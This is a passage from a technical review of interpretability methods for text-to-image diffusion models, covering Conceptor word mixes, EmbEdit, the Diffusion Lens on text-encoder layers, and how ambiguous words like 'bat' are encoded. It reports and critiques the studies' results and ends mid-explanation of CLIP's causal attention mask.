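For one image of a snake, the words that remained were "twisted" and "gecko". For another they were "hose" and "gecko". According to the project page for *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, the body has the shape of a hose, while the head and skin come from the gecko. A camel got its colour and texture from "cashmere". None of these pictures contains a gecko, a hose or a sweater, so a list of visible objects would have missed these links. Which words remain may depend on the order of removal, though. If "hose"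 and "twisted" both supply the curve of the body, the method could drop whichever it tries removing first and keep the other.

Chefer and colleagues shortened the mix of words describing "painter" for each of 100 images, and 67 of the shortened mixes still included at least one famous artist, although the prompt named none. Removing the artists' names from the mix completely changed the painting in the picture or made it disappear.

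Chefer and colleagues varied the weight of "nerdy" in the mix for "professor" and found that it controlled the professor's baldness, as well as his glasses, his suit and the library behind him. Because they changed the weight directly, the result is better evidence that the vector affects the hair than a heat map would be. But a reader who saw "nerdy" on the list would be unlikely to guess that it affects hair, and the experiment does not separate the baldness from the other changes.

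The experiment also provides little evidence about the word "bald". In one example, one ingredient of a substitute for "professor" affected hair, but there was no equally large change to other words for comparison. Chefer and colleagues did not include "bald" among the 188 concepts they studied. Their list has a few adjectives, such as "eloquent" and "dull", but most of its single words are nouns.

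They also used the mixes to look for social biases. "Secretary" included "girl" and "ladies", and "opera singer" included "obese". Lowering the weights of such words made the secretaries and singers more varied while keeping the other features of the images. The mix for "journalist" included "jews", a connection that they say isn't necessarily visible in the pictures, which makes it hard to check. The model might really associate the two words, or the training might have given "jews" some weight for a reason unrelated to how the model draws journalists.

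### How well the mixes reproduce the images

For each of the 188 concepts, Chefer and colleagues generated images from 100 new seeds, once with the original word and once with the mix. They compared Conceptor with six other methods. Two use BLIP-2, a model that writes captions for images, and a third, PEZ, searches for a prompt that reproduces a set of pictures. The other three break the U-Net's activity into components using standard techniques (PCA, k-means and NMF).

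| Method | CLIP image similarity (higher is better) | LPIPS distance (lower is better) | FID over all concepts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, weighted words | 66.3 | 0.60 | 46.6 |
| BLIP-2, one caption | 78.7 | 0.57 | 23.7 |
| PEZ | 79.1 | 0.56 | 18.2 |
| NMF | 80.0 | 0.53 | 21.6 |
| k-means | 82.5 | 0.53 | 21.3 |
| PCA | 83.0 | 0.53 | 19.8 |
| Conceptor | 86.2 | 0.44 | 9.8 |

The first measure compares the content of two images made from the same seed, and the second estimates how different they would look to a person. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. Two sets that both came from the original words had an FID of 7.1, so Conceptor's 9.8 is close to the best one could expect. The first measure is slightly biased towards Conceptor, because Chefer and colleagues used the same kind of similarity score to decide which version of each mix to keep. Conceptor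 also leads on the other two measures, which don't have this bias.

Reproducing the images takes many words. On the 28 professions in the list, mixes of 50 words had a similarity of 87.0, compared with 82.9 for mixes of 10 and 85.6 for mixes of 100. The few names a reader remembers from the "president" mix are therefore only part of what makes it work. The small network also mattered, since similarity fell to 78.0 when Chefer and colleagues learned the weights directly instead.

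The researchers also tested whether people find the mixes convincing. Participants saw six images of a concept and chose which of three descriptions best captured all their features. Of 160 responses, 70% favoured Conceptor, 26.9% the BLIP-2 caption and 3.1% PEZ. The descriptions of "rapper" may show why people preferred Conceptor. BLIP-2 gave "man, hat, shirt", PEZ gave strings such as "sturridge" and "noneeminem", and Conceptor gave "Tupac", "Drake" and "hood". The study covered only eight concepts, and it measured whether the descriptions seemed plausible to people, not whether they were faithful to the model.

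### Many mixes for the same pictures

Chefer and colleagues call their mixes faithful because the mixes reproduce the images. This is a weaker standard than matching what the model computes, because two very different vectors could produce the same images.

Even the same vector can have several explanations. In the invented example, weights of 0.5 for "scalp", 0.3 for "shaved" and 0.2 for "elderly" gave (0.9, 0.8). Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 give exactly the same result:

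$$0.1\,(1,0)+0.2\,(0,2)+0.4\,(2,1)=(0.9,\,0.8)$$

The model would draw the same man in both cases, but the first mix suggests that "bald" is mostly about the scalp and the second that it is mostly about old age. Conceptor chooses among thousands of words to build a vector of 1,024 numbers, so during training many different mixes can produce the same vector. Two mixes are much less likely to match exactly once only 50 words are left. But the final mix doesn't have to match any particular vector, as long as it denoises the images well.

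Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations can produce the same vector, but they argue that the small network and the sparsity term lead the method to a stable answer. To test this, they repeated the training for each concept with two new sets of images and new starting values, and counted how many of the original words reappeared.

| Words compared | Concrete concepts | Abstract concepts |
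|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 80.3% | 72.0% |
| Top 25 | 70.7% | 63.8% |
| Top 50 | 57.9% | 51.3% |

The top of the list is fairly stable, even though these figures count a synonym as a miss. The lower entries change more, but they also have smaller weights. So "Obama" would probably appear again if someone repeated the analysis of "president". This stability doesn't show that the mix is faithful to the model. If the small network is biased towards certain kinds of embedding, every run will tend to produce the same mix, even if another possible mix describes the model better.

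Another difficulty is that Conceptor never considers most of the vocabulary. To remove punctuation and speed up training, Chefer and colleagues first cut the roughly 50,000 entries to the 5,000 most similar to the average of the training images, as measured by CLIP. This favours plausible explanations, because a word that doesn't resemble the images is excluded even if Stable Diffusion relies on it.

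They defend this choice with a test that used only the 50 words closest to the images. Similarity on the professions fell from 87.0 to 80.1, so Conceptor does more than pick the words that best match the pictures. But the test doesn't show what the method would find among the other nine tenths of the vocabulary.

### When the substitute works better than the word

Another experiment shows that the pseudo-token and the original word aren't equivalent. Chefer and colleagues added noise to 100 new images of each concept and found that the denoising network predicted the noise better with the pseudo-token than with the word used to generate the images. In one example, they added noise to a picture of a nurse and had the model restore it. The model sometimes added a hat or a face mask or turned the picture black and white when given the word "nurse", but it kept the original features when given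 the pseudo-token.

Chefer and colleagues had expected the pseudo-token and the word to differ. They argue that the word generated each image from one particular noise pattern, so it isn't necessarily the best prompt for removing other noise from the finished image. The pseudo-token could also take any value within a continuous range, so training could fit it more closely to the images. They write that it learns "additional features" which improve the denoising. This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the mix explains the word. Some of the 50 words may be there because they help with denoising, even though they play no part in what the model does with "nurse".

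They also trained a third vector without requiring it to be a sum of real words. It denoised the images best, but nobody can read an explanation from it. If better denoising meant greater faithfulness, this vector would be the most faithful account of "nurse", even more faithful than the word itself.

Conceptor also produces sensible mixes when there is no word to explain. Chefer and colleagues applied it to photographs of a plush sloth and a monster doll, which Stable Diffusion had not generated. The sloth's mix included "plush", "fluffy" and "knitted", and the monster's included "woolly", as well as "crab" and "shrimp" because of its odd limbs. Chefer and colleagues take these results as a sign of the method's power. But they also mean that a meaningful list isn't evidence of how the model represents a word, because here the list could only describe the photographs.

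A word can also act differently in a mix than in a prompt. On its own, "link" makes Stable Diffusion draw Link, a video-game character, but in the mix for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides of the picture. This can happen because the text encoder processes the combined vector as a whole, so the effects of the words don't simply add up. Chefer and colleagues list this as a limitation but also see an advantage, since single words can take on new meanings in combination and so describe phrases like "elegance on a plate". Still, the ordinary meaning of "link" or "nerdy" is an unreliable guide to what the word does in the mix.

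Some of the findings hold up when the set-up changes. With a different loss based on CLIP, the mix for "painter" still included Monet and Picasso, along with "painter" itself, which explains nothing. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a different text encoder, American presidents still dominated the mix for "president". The published list for "painter" in that version is incomplete, but it has words such as "watercolor", "canvas" and "brush" and no famous artists, so that version may rely less on famous artists.

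Conceptor is therefore most useful for generating hypotheses. If the mix for "bald" included "elderly", researchers could measure how often the word "bald" itself makes people in the images look older. *Finding a concept's features* directly in the model's activity, rather than through its vocabulary, is a different approach that needs its own tests.

### Learned tokens that lie far from real words

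The vector that Chefer and colleagues trained without restrictions is the kind that a technique called Textual Inversion produces. A user supplies a few photographs of, say, a particular cat, and a program adjusts a new token embedding until the model can draw that cat. The new token then works in prompts like a word. Its embedding can be any vector, and it is often very different from the embedding of a real word.

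Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, compared such tokens with the ordinary vocabulary. Embeddings of ordinary vocabulary had a length of about 0.4, while the learned ones were often longer than 20. The learned token for a cat also pointed away from "cat" and "kitten". An embedding's direction carries most of its meaning. The nearest neighbours of "apple" by direction were "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg", while the nearest by ordinary distance were fragments such as "altrin" and "heartnews".

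A learned token with a very long vector takes in little from the rest of the prompt. The text encoder adds a position vector to each token and then rescales the result, so if a token is 50 times as long as usual, its position has roughly a fiftieth of its usual influence. Each layer then adds an update of limited size, which turns a long vector less than a short one. Kim and colleagues measured an average turn of 21.3 degrees per layer for these long tokens, compared with 33.5 degrees for tokens kept at a normal length. A request for a painting of a particular dog in a Santa hat might therefore produce the dog without the hat.

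Length may not be the only reason that learned tokens make the model follow prompts less well. *How do Textual Inversion tokens destroy prompts?* (2024), a community post on Hugging Face, examines a single learned token for a toy cat. It reports that the token's length was 3.1, about eight times the average, and that shortening it had almost no effect on how well the model followed the prompt. Kim and colleagues found that shortening did help, but made the likeness poorer. Their evidence covers many more subjects, so the post is better read as a sign that the problem varies from token to token.

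Learned tokens for properties can be just as unusual. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports one whose vector is more than 50 times as long as those of real attribute words and has little similarity to them in direction. A vector learned from pictures of bald men could therefore produce convincing images of bald men and still reveal very little about the word "bald".

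Conceptor avoids part of this problem by building its vector from real embeddings. But its weights don't have to add up to one, and the cosine in the sparsity term ignores length, so nothing in the formulas keeps the pseudo-token at a normal length. Using only real embeddings also limits what the mix can express. *CusConcept* (2024) describes a later method for separating an object in a photograph from its attributes, which also begins with a weighted sum of vocabulary embeddings. The paper describes this sum as too limited to capture everything about the object, so the method uses it only as the starting point for unrestricted training.

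### Changing the embedding of the word itself

Researchers can avoid the problem of a substitute by changing the word's own embedding. *Minimal, Local, and Robust* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) does this with EmbEdit, a method meant to change what the model assumes when a prompt leaves something out, for example that a nurse is a woman or that a bear is brown. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, EmbEdit changes only the 768 numbers stored for a token such as "bear".

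To make polar bears the default, EmbEdit runs the text encoder on "a photo of bear" and on "a photo of polar bear". It then adjusts the embedding of "bear" to reduce the difference between the two outputs:

$$L=\frac{1}{t\,d}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(h^{(j,i)}_{\text{bear}}-h^{(j,i)}_{\text{polar bear}}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the encoder's output, $t$ is the number of positions compared and $d$ is the number of entries at each. Training stops when the difference falls to a set fraction of its starting value, usually 0.2 or 0.3. This step doesn't use the denoising network, and all the other weights stay the same, so a prompt without the edited token gives exactly the same image as before.

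He and colleagues tested the method on a published set of 104 edits, using CLIP to classify the images. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images that showed the new default rose from 11.0% to 93.2% for the edited prompt. For related prompts, such as "bear on the tree", it rose from 12.0% to 82.7%. For things that should have stayed the same, the share of correct images fell from 88.6% to 77.1%.

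Since the method leaves other words alone, that fall presumably comes from test prompts that share a token with the edited phrase. "Ice cream", for example, is two tokens, and after He and colleagues changed its default to strawberry, "a bucket of ice" turned out red as well. They also list 27 edits that they removed as unsuitable, including a green cat and a blue banana, and the results would probably be worse with those included.

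The experiments on professions are more relevant to what a word implies. In them, EmbEdit moves the profession's encoding towards the midpoint between its female and male versions. He and colleagues include "nurse" among their example images and give figures for six other professions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, based on 144 images each.

| Profession | Women before the edit | Women after the edit |
|---|---|---|
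| Hairdresser | 77.1% | 49.3% |
| CEO | 5.6% | 39.6% |
| Teacher | 80.6% | 57.6% |
| Lawyer | 29.9% | 55.8% |
| Housekeeper | 97.2% | 43.8% |
| Farmer | 3.5% | 55.6% |

Changing one token embedding is therefore enough to change a strong association in the images. This is stronger evidence than a mix of other words can provide, because the edit acts on the word that people use. But it doesn't show that the association was originally stored in that embedding. The edit makes the encoder's output for "bear" resemble its output for "polar bear", and the denoising network can already draw polar bears. This could work even if the association between "bear" and brown fur came entirely from the denoising network.

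He and colleagues offer separate evidence that the embeddings contain such associations. They had ChatGPT list 100 objects that are usually red and 100 that are usually yellow, and trained a simple probe to predict the colour from the token embeddings. On objects it hadn't seen, the probe was right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its mistakes included "clown fish" and "sunsets", which can be either colour. The embedding of "apple" thus contains information about its colour, but Stable Diffusion may not use it, just as it may not use the information that probes found in attention maps.

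Further tests with new prompts suggest that the embedding is only part of the explanation. Before any edit, 65% of the images for "a lawyer is working" showed women, but none of those for "a lawyer is laughing" did. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 37 images per prompt, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Both prompts start from the same stored vector for "lawyer", so the difference must arise later, when the text encoder and the denoising network combine that vector with the rest of the sentence.

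## Images drawn from the text encoder's intermediate layers

The associations of "lawyer" change with the rest of the sentence, so the token embedding can't fully explain them, and the text encoder is the next place to look. Its layers hold only vectors, which nobody can read directly. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) turns these vectors into images by stopping the encoder partway and giving its unfinished output to the denoising network.

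### How the Diffusion Lens works

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 24 layers. Normally a prompt passes through all of them and then through a final normalisation before it reaches the denoising network. The Diffusion Lens skips every layer after a chosen layer $l$ but keeps the normalisation:

$$I=\text{Diff}\big(\text{ln}_f(h^{l})\big)$$

Here $h^l$ denotes the vectors at all positions, including padding, after layer $l$, $\text{ln}_f$ is the final normalisation, and Diff is the whole denoising process that produces the image $I$. The method needs no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

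The normalisation matters because vectors from different layers can differ greatly in size. In its usual form, it subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $g$ and shift $b$ to each entry:

$$\text{ln}_f(h)=g\cdot\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

For example, if we ignore $g$ and $b$, the made-up vectors (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so their difference in size disappears. But (3, 1, 2) becomes (1.22, −1.22, 0), which is still a different pattern. The step can therefore give an early layer's vectors the right scale, but it can't rearrange their contents into the form the last layer would have produced.

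Toker and colleagues found that the images were meaningless without this step. They preferred it to a learned translation between layers because a translation could add information that the layer doesn't contain.

### A cake on a cloud

For the prompt "A cake on a cloud", the picture from layer 8 already shows both a cake and a cloud, but the cloud is a decoration on the cake. In the picture from layer 20, the clouds are frosting. Only the picture from the final layer shows the cake on a cloud.

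Toker and colleagues compare the early layers to a "bag of concepts", with the objects present but no clear relation between them. The picture from layer 8 shows that the denoising network can get "cake" and "cloud" from that layer's output. It's less clear where the decoration comes from. The network has to put the cloud somewhere, and if the input doesn't specify where, it may use an arrangement that was common in its training images. The frosting could then reflect those images more than anything the encoder computed at layer 20.

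### When objects, colours and relations appear

Toker and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP-type encoder, and DeepFloyd, another openly released image generator, which uses the language model T5-XXL as its encoder. They generated a picture from every fourth encoder layer, using four seeds per prompt. This gave six pictures per seed for Stable Diffusion and seven for DeepFloyd.

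For colours, the researchers sampled 80 prompts that named an object, a coloured object or two coloured objects. For relations, they used 40 prompts that joined two objects with "in" or "on". Ten annotators and the model GPT-4V then answered yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether an object appeared in the right colour. GPT-4V answered 37% of the roughly 66,560 questions across all experiments, and the annotators answered the rest.

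Simple prompts came out right at earlier layers than complex ones. Toker and colleagues give these ranges for DeepFloyd:

| Prompt | Layers where correct pictures emerge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 4–16 | "A cow", complete at layer 8 |
| One coloured object | 16–20 | "A yellow dolphin", correct at layer 16 |
| Two coloured objects | 20–24 | "A pink snail and an orange donut", correct at layer 24 |

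In DeepFloyd, both colours often appeared before both objects did, while in Stable Diffusion the objects came first. A colour could also appear on the wrong object. At an early layer, one prompt produced a raccoon and a rocket with some blue and some pink, but the rocket didn't turn blue until the last layer.

These layer numbers are approximate. The annotators were told to lean towards "yes", which would make concepts seem to appear earlier. They also disagreed fairly often about whether one of two objects was present, with agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) of 0.48, compared with 0.87 for familiar animals. Toker and colleagues attribute this to early pictures in which the two objects blend together, and those pictures determine when a compound prompt counts as correct.

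The main results also include only prompts for which every picture from the final layer was right, so the final layer's score is perfect by construction and no earlier layer can beat it. Toker and colleagues analysed the failures separately. Among failed prompts with one coloured object or a relation, about 80% had a correct picture at some earlier layer. Part of this could be luck, since there were several earlier layers to try. Still, the encoder's later layers may sometimes spoil a picture that an earlier layer would have got right.

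The pictures can also distinguish between failures that look alike in the final image. For "A green cat and a blue rocket", intermediate layers produced the green cat and the blue rocket separately, but the final image didn't combine them. For "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer. Toker and colleagues suggest that "black bear" is a common phrase in the training data, so the word "black" makes the bear more likely to come out black. They also looked at prompts with two coloured objects that failed at least three quarters of the time. In 40% of these cases for DeepFloyd and 70% for Stable Diffusion, at least one object did not appear in its colour at any earlier layer.

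### Common and rare concepts

Toker and colleagues next compared 20 familiar animals, such as the kangaroo, with 27 less familiar ones, such as the dik-dik, a small antelope. They classed an animal as familiar if its Wikipedia page had at least 1,500 daily visits and as less familiar if it had fewer than 800. They also confirmed that the familiar names were more frequent in LAION, a large collection of captioned images. In DeepFloyd, familiar animals appeared as early as layer 8, while accurate pictures of the less familiar ones came mostly from the top layers.

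Across the encoder's layers, a rare animal often appeared first as some kind of animal, then as a mammal, and only later as the right species. Similarly, pictures of 30 celebrities showed a human figure first and a recognisable face only in the final layers. Toker and colleagues conclude that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually, whereas earlier research on language models had located facts in particular layers.

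Tokenization is another possible reason for the delay. If a rare name is split into several tokens, the encoder has to combine them before it can represent the animal. An experiment with rare and common names of equal token length would distinguish between the two explanations. "Bald" is short and common, which suggests it would appear early, but it's also an adjective, and the colour adjectives appeared late. The published results therefore don't predict at which layer baldness would appear in the images.

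### CLIP and T5

CLIP and T5 also differed in which of two objects in a caption appeared first. Toker and colleagues took COCO captions with two nouns, one of which depended grammatically on the other. The main noun comes first in "a dog on a sofa", where "sofa" depends on "dog", and second in "a kitchen table". They sampled 40 captions of each type and recorded which object appeared at an earlier layer. In some captions, both appeared at the same layer.

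| Model and encoder | Main noun in the caption | First noun appears earlier | Second noun appears earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd (T5) | First | 50.8% | 33.9% |
| DeepFloyd (T5) | Second | 35.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion (CLIP) | First | 58.4% | 23.8% |
| Stable Diffusion (CLIP) | Second | 54.9% | 27.9% |

With T5, the main noun tended to appear in earlier layers regardless of its position in the prompt, while with CLIP, the first noun tended to appear earlier. Toker and colleagues suggest that training may explain this difference, since T5 was trained on text alone and CLIP on matching captions to images. The direction of attention could also matter, because each position in T5 can draw on later words as well as earlier ones, while CLIP's positions can't draw on later words. The samples are small, so the T5 result in particular needs repeating.

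The encoders also seemed to retrieve rare animals differently. With CLIP, the first meaningful picture already looked much like the final animal, and later layers mostly refined it. The pictures progressed gradually from "animal" to "mammal" to species more clearly with T5. Toker and colleagues base this contrast on example pictures, and their counts for Stable Diffusion follow a pattern similar to DeepFloyd's.

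None of these comparisons isolates the encoder, because DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion also have different denoising networks. If one network is better at producing images from intermediate-layer output, its encoder will seem to finish processing the prompt at an earlier layer.

### Missing or unreadable

That problem affects the whole method, because the denoising network learned to draw only from the encoder's final output. A wrong picture from layer 8 may mean that layer 8 doesn't yet represent what the prompt describes, or that it does so in a form the denoising network can't use.

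A good picture is therefore stronger evidence than a bad one. Suppose someone generated "a photo of a bald man" from each layer's output, and the man had hair at layer 8 but none at layer 16. The layer 16 picture would show that this layer's output is enough to make the denoising network draw a bald head, but the layer 8 picture would not show that baldness was missing from layer 8. Even the layer 16 picture would not show what the model does in normal use, when the encoder runs its remaining layers and the denoising network never receives layer 16's output.

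Toker and colleagues only partly answer the objection. They argue that the final normalisation brings the vectors into the space that cross-attention uses, and they describe each picture as the encoder's state "as interpreted by the diffusion model". That description is accurate, but they go beyond it when they treat the layer at which a concept appears in the pictures as the layer at which the encoder has built it.

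In *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) used 100 prompts to measure how much closer the normalisation brings the spread of values in an intermediate layer to that in the final output. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is roughly how far the values would have to move to match, fell from 0.20 before the normalisation to 0.05 after it. The normalised values are therefore in a range close to that of the final output. But this measure ignores which entry holds which number. In the invented example, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) would have a distance of zero, although a network could produce very different outputs from them.

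Won and colleagues also point out that, strictly speaking, no layer can add information about the prompt. Each layer computes its output $c_f$ only from the output $c_h$ of an earlier one, so the mutual information with the prompt $Y$ can stay the same or fall, but never rise:

$$I(Y;c_h)\ \ge\ I(Y;c_f)$$

They take this as a reason to expect more detail in early layers. But the inequality also holds when nothing is lost, so it doesn't prove that the final output lacks anything. It does clarify what "missing" can mean. The word "yellow" is in the prompt from the start, so when the dolphin turns yellow at layer 16, either the encoder has only then linked the colour to the dolphin, or it has only then put that link into a form the denoising network can use.

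### Tests with early layers

Won and colleagues then used early layers to improve pictures. Image generators often ignore an adjective that contradicts a well-known object, as in "Glass Saturn" or "Knitted Mona Lisa". During the early denoising steps, they added a fifth of the normalised output of the encoder's first layer to the final output:

$$\tilde c=c_f+0.2\,c_h$$

They scored the results with a model that estimates the probability that a picture shows what its prompt describes. On 504 prompts of this kind, the average score rose from 0.596 to 0.621 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 0.625 to 0.707 in Stable Diffusion 3. The largest gain was in Stable Diffusion 3, from 0.525 to 0.716, on prompts for landmarks made of unusual materials.

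One variant, which bears more directly on the objection, replaced the final output entirely with the first layer's output during the early steps. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the score for celestial objects made of odd materials rose slightly, from 0.685 to 0.700, while the score for artworks in an odd genre fell from 0.688 to 0.658. Larger losses would be likely if the network couldn't use the first layer's output at all. But the final output was used for the remaining steps and could have repaired the picture, so the test doesn't show that the first layer is enough by itself.

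The improvement also has a side effect similar to one seen in the heat maps. When Won and colleagues asked for "Big Ben made of clay", the background also took on features of clay. Adding the first layer may therefore strengthen the adjective throughout the picture without helping the model attach it to the right object.

A more direct test is to train a denoising network from the beginning on vectors from an intermediate layer, so that they are no longer unlike the ones it was trained on. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this with the language model Mistral-7B in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. They used the design of Stable Diffusion 2 and trained each network on the same 46 million captioned images, changing only the source of the text vectors. They used GPT-4o to score how well the pictures matched 1,600 prompts. The scores aren't comparable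 with those of Won and colleagues, who used a different judge.

| Text encoder | Layer used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0 (first) | 0.375 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 0.710 |
| Mistral-7B | 33 (last) | 0.675 |
| Mistral-7B | All, normalised and averaged | 0.769 |
| T5-XXL | Last | 0.741 |
| T5-XXL | All, normalised and averaged | 0.747 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | Last | 0.622 |

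The network trained on layer 0 did far worse than the others. Unfamiliar input can't explain this, because the network was trained on that layer's format, so the encoder's processing must supply something that the denoising network doesn't easily learn to do for itself. This supports Toker and colleagues' reading of the very earliest pictures. But layer 15 worked better than the last layer, so a network trained on an encoder's middle layers may get more from them than it would from the last one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's training, which prepares its last layers to predict the next word.

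The question remains open for Stable Diffusion. Wang and colleagues tested single layers only in Mistral, and tested none between layers 0 and 15, where many objects first appear in Toker and colleagues' pictures. Averaging T5's layers barely changed its score, which suggests that its last layer keeps most of the useful information from the earlier ones. CLIP scored lower, but it is a much smaller encoder (354 million weights, compared with T5's 4.7 billion), and the score doesn't show at which layer it falls behind. To settle the question for CLIP, someone would have to train denoising networks on several of its layers and check whether the yellow dolphin still appears late.

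### Later versions of the technique

*Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) adapts the technique to networks that encode images instead of text. It also produces images of what individual parts of a layer contribute, whereas Toker and colleagues produced images only for whole layers.

*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) describes a related method for models that both answer questions and generate pictures. It takes one word's vector from an intermediate layer, centres and rescales it, and inserts it into a separate request for a drawing. The aim is to reveal concepts that the model may use in an answer without mentioning them. The paper chooses centring and rescaling after comparing how often this and other methods, including the final normalisation from the Diffusion Lens, draw a concept that a question describes but doesn't name. If a concept doesn't appear in a drawing, the reason may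 therefore be the method used as well as the contents of the layer.

Some newer generators use intermediate layers in normal operation. *Semantic Routing* (2026) combines the outputs of many layers of a language model, with weights that can change over the denoising steps and between blocks of the image network. *GRAN-TED* (2025) reports that an average over all layers guides image generation better than a single layer does. The denoising network in such a generator has had some training on intermediate layers, but only in combination, so an image drawn from one layer alone could still misrepresent what that layer encodes.

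The original Diffusion Lens also passes on the vectors at every position together. Its pictures of "a photo of a bald man" could show at which layer the whole prompt starts to produce a bald head, but not whether the vector for "bald", "man" or the end marker is responsible. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) draw pictures from single positions, but only from the encoder's final output.

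## Whether one token holds one meaning

An image generated from the vector at a single token position can explain a word only if that vector holds the word's meaning and no other. Ambiguous words are a good test because anyone can see when two meanings appear in the same image.

### Two senses in one picture

In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) gave OpenAI's DALL-E 2 prompts such as "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium". A person would take "bat" to mean either the animal or the sports equipment, but 11 of the 12 images showed both. Across 17 such prompts, with 12 images each, 80.3% of the images showed both senses.

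Ordinary prompts would give a much lower figure, because Rassin and colleagues wrote these prompts to bring out the effect, mostly by adding context that suited a word's less usual sense. "Fan" normally produced the cooling device, but "a fan at a hot sports event" produced both the device and a supporter every time. Only "bass" and "date" produced both senses without added context. The effect rarely occurred when the prompt specified the sense, as in "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium".

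A prompt can produce images of both senses of a word without containing the word. "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both kinds of crane, but "a bird and a construction site" did not.

In preliminary tests, Rassin and colleagues saw double senses less often in Stable Diffusion. Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, later measured how common they are in eleven openly released models, including SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. They generated 50 images per model for each of 171 ambiguous words. Crowd workers judged that about 95% of the images did not show two senses, although they couldn't agree on roughly one image in ten. Some images showed a sense that wasn't on the study's list, such as Batman for "bat". An ambiguous word on its own therefore usually produces one sense, but its encoding could still contain the other.

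### Adding encodings together

*Schrödinger's Bat* (White and Cotterell, 2022) proposed that CLIP encodes an ambiguous word as a sum of its senses, and that the denoising network sometimes draws all of them. A translation program has to output one French word for "bat", but an image generator can draw more than one sense in the same image.

They first tested whether Stable Diffusion can draw two things from a sum. They encoded two prompts separately and gave the denoising network the average:

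$$c=0.5\,\text{CLIP}(s_1)+0.5\,\text{CLIP}(s_2)$$

Averaging "cat" and "tree" produced both in 22 of 30 images, but averaging "bear" and "hat" did so in only 5. Across nine pairs, a mean of 41.5% of images contained both things, and most of the others showed one of the two. White and Cotterell report only pairs for which they had already seen the method work, so 41.5% isn't a typical success rate. "Cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal, and "a completely black cat" and "a completely white cat" produced a cat with both colours. Properties may therefore blend where objects would appear side by side. The average of a bald man and a long-haired man might be one man with thin hair, though this is a guess.

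This test averaged all 77 positions, so it shows that a whole encoding can carry two things, not that one position can. The second test changed only the vector at the ambiguous word. White and Cotterell wrote sentences in sets of three, such as "a bat in a box", "a fruit bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a store", and recorded the vector at "bat" in each. They used singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main directions in which vectors vary, to compare the ambiguous sentences with the others. From the result they estimated a vector for each sense, $v_1$ for the animal and $v_2$ for the sports equipment. To push the word's vector $v$ towards the second sense, they calculated

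$$\tilde v=v-\text{proj}_U(v)+\frac{\lVert v_2\rVert}{\lVert v_2^{\perp}\rVert}\,v_2^{\perp},\qquad v_2^{\perp}=v_2-\text{proj}(v_2,v_1)$$

Here $U$ is the plane that contains $v_1$ and $v_2$, and $\text{proj}$ is the part of a vector that lies in a given plane or direction. The formula removes the part of $v$ that lies in $U$, then adds the part of $v_2$ that is perpendicular to $v_1$, stretched to the length of $v_2$.

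In an invented example, $v_1$ is (2, 0, 0), $v_2$ is (3, 4, 0) and $v$ is (1, 1, 6). Removing the part of $v$ that lies in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ leaves (0, 0, 6). The part of $v_2$ perpendicular to $v_1$ is (0, 4, 0), and stretching it to the length of $v_2$ gives (0, 5, 0). Adding the two results gives the edited vector, (0, 5, 6). Its third number, which stands for everything else about the word, is still 6.

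White and Cotterell tried this on 14 prompts. These are five of the results, each out of 30 images:

| Prompt | Intended sense | Only that sense, before | Only that sense, after | Both senses, before | Both senses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bat | sports equipment | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| a bass | fish | 14 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| a crane | machine | 4 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| a seal on an envelope | wax seal | 0 | 21 | 2 | 7 |
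| a trunk | luggage | 15 | 30 | 2 | 0 |

The vector at the word clearly affects which sense appears, but it's less clear that the vector started as a sum of senses. Any vector can be split into a part inside a chosen plane and a remainder, and a strong push towards "fish" might produce a fish from an unambiguous word too, which White and Cotterell don't report trying. They also found that the vectors from ambiguous sentences tended to have negative dot products with both sense directions, whereas a simple sum of the two senses would more naturally have positive ones. Because "baseball" came before "bat" in every sentence about the sports equipment, the direction for that sense may partly represent baseball.

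For "a bat", the edit increased the number of images showing both senses from zero to eight, probably because other positions still carried the animal sense. White and Cotterell acknowledge that the encodings they did not edit may contain relevant information, so it matters which positions can receive information from which others.

### Why "bald" is the same before "man" and "eagle"

*TextBoost* (2024) explains that the output of CLIP's text encoder at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. The encoder therefore produces the same output for "bald" in "a bald man" and "a bald eagle", because the two prompts are identical up to and including that word.

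1. Before the first layer, each position holds its token embedding plus its position vector. Positions 0 to 2 have the same tokens in both prompts, so they hold the same vectors.

2. In the first layer, self-attention gives position $i$ a weighted average of the values $v_j$ at other positions. A mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Only the positions up to $i$ remain:

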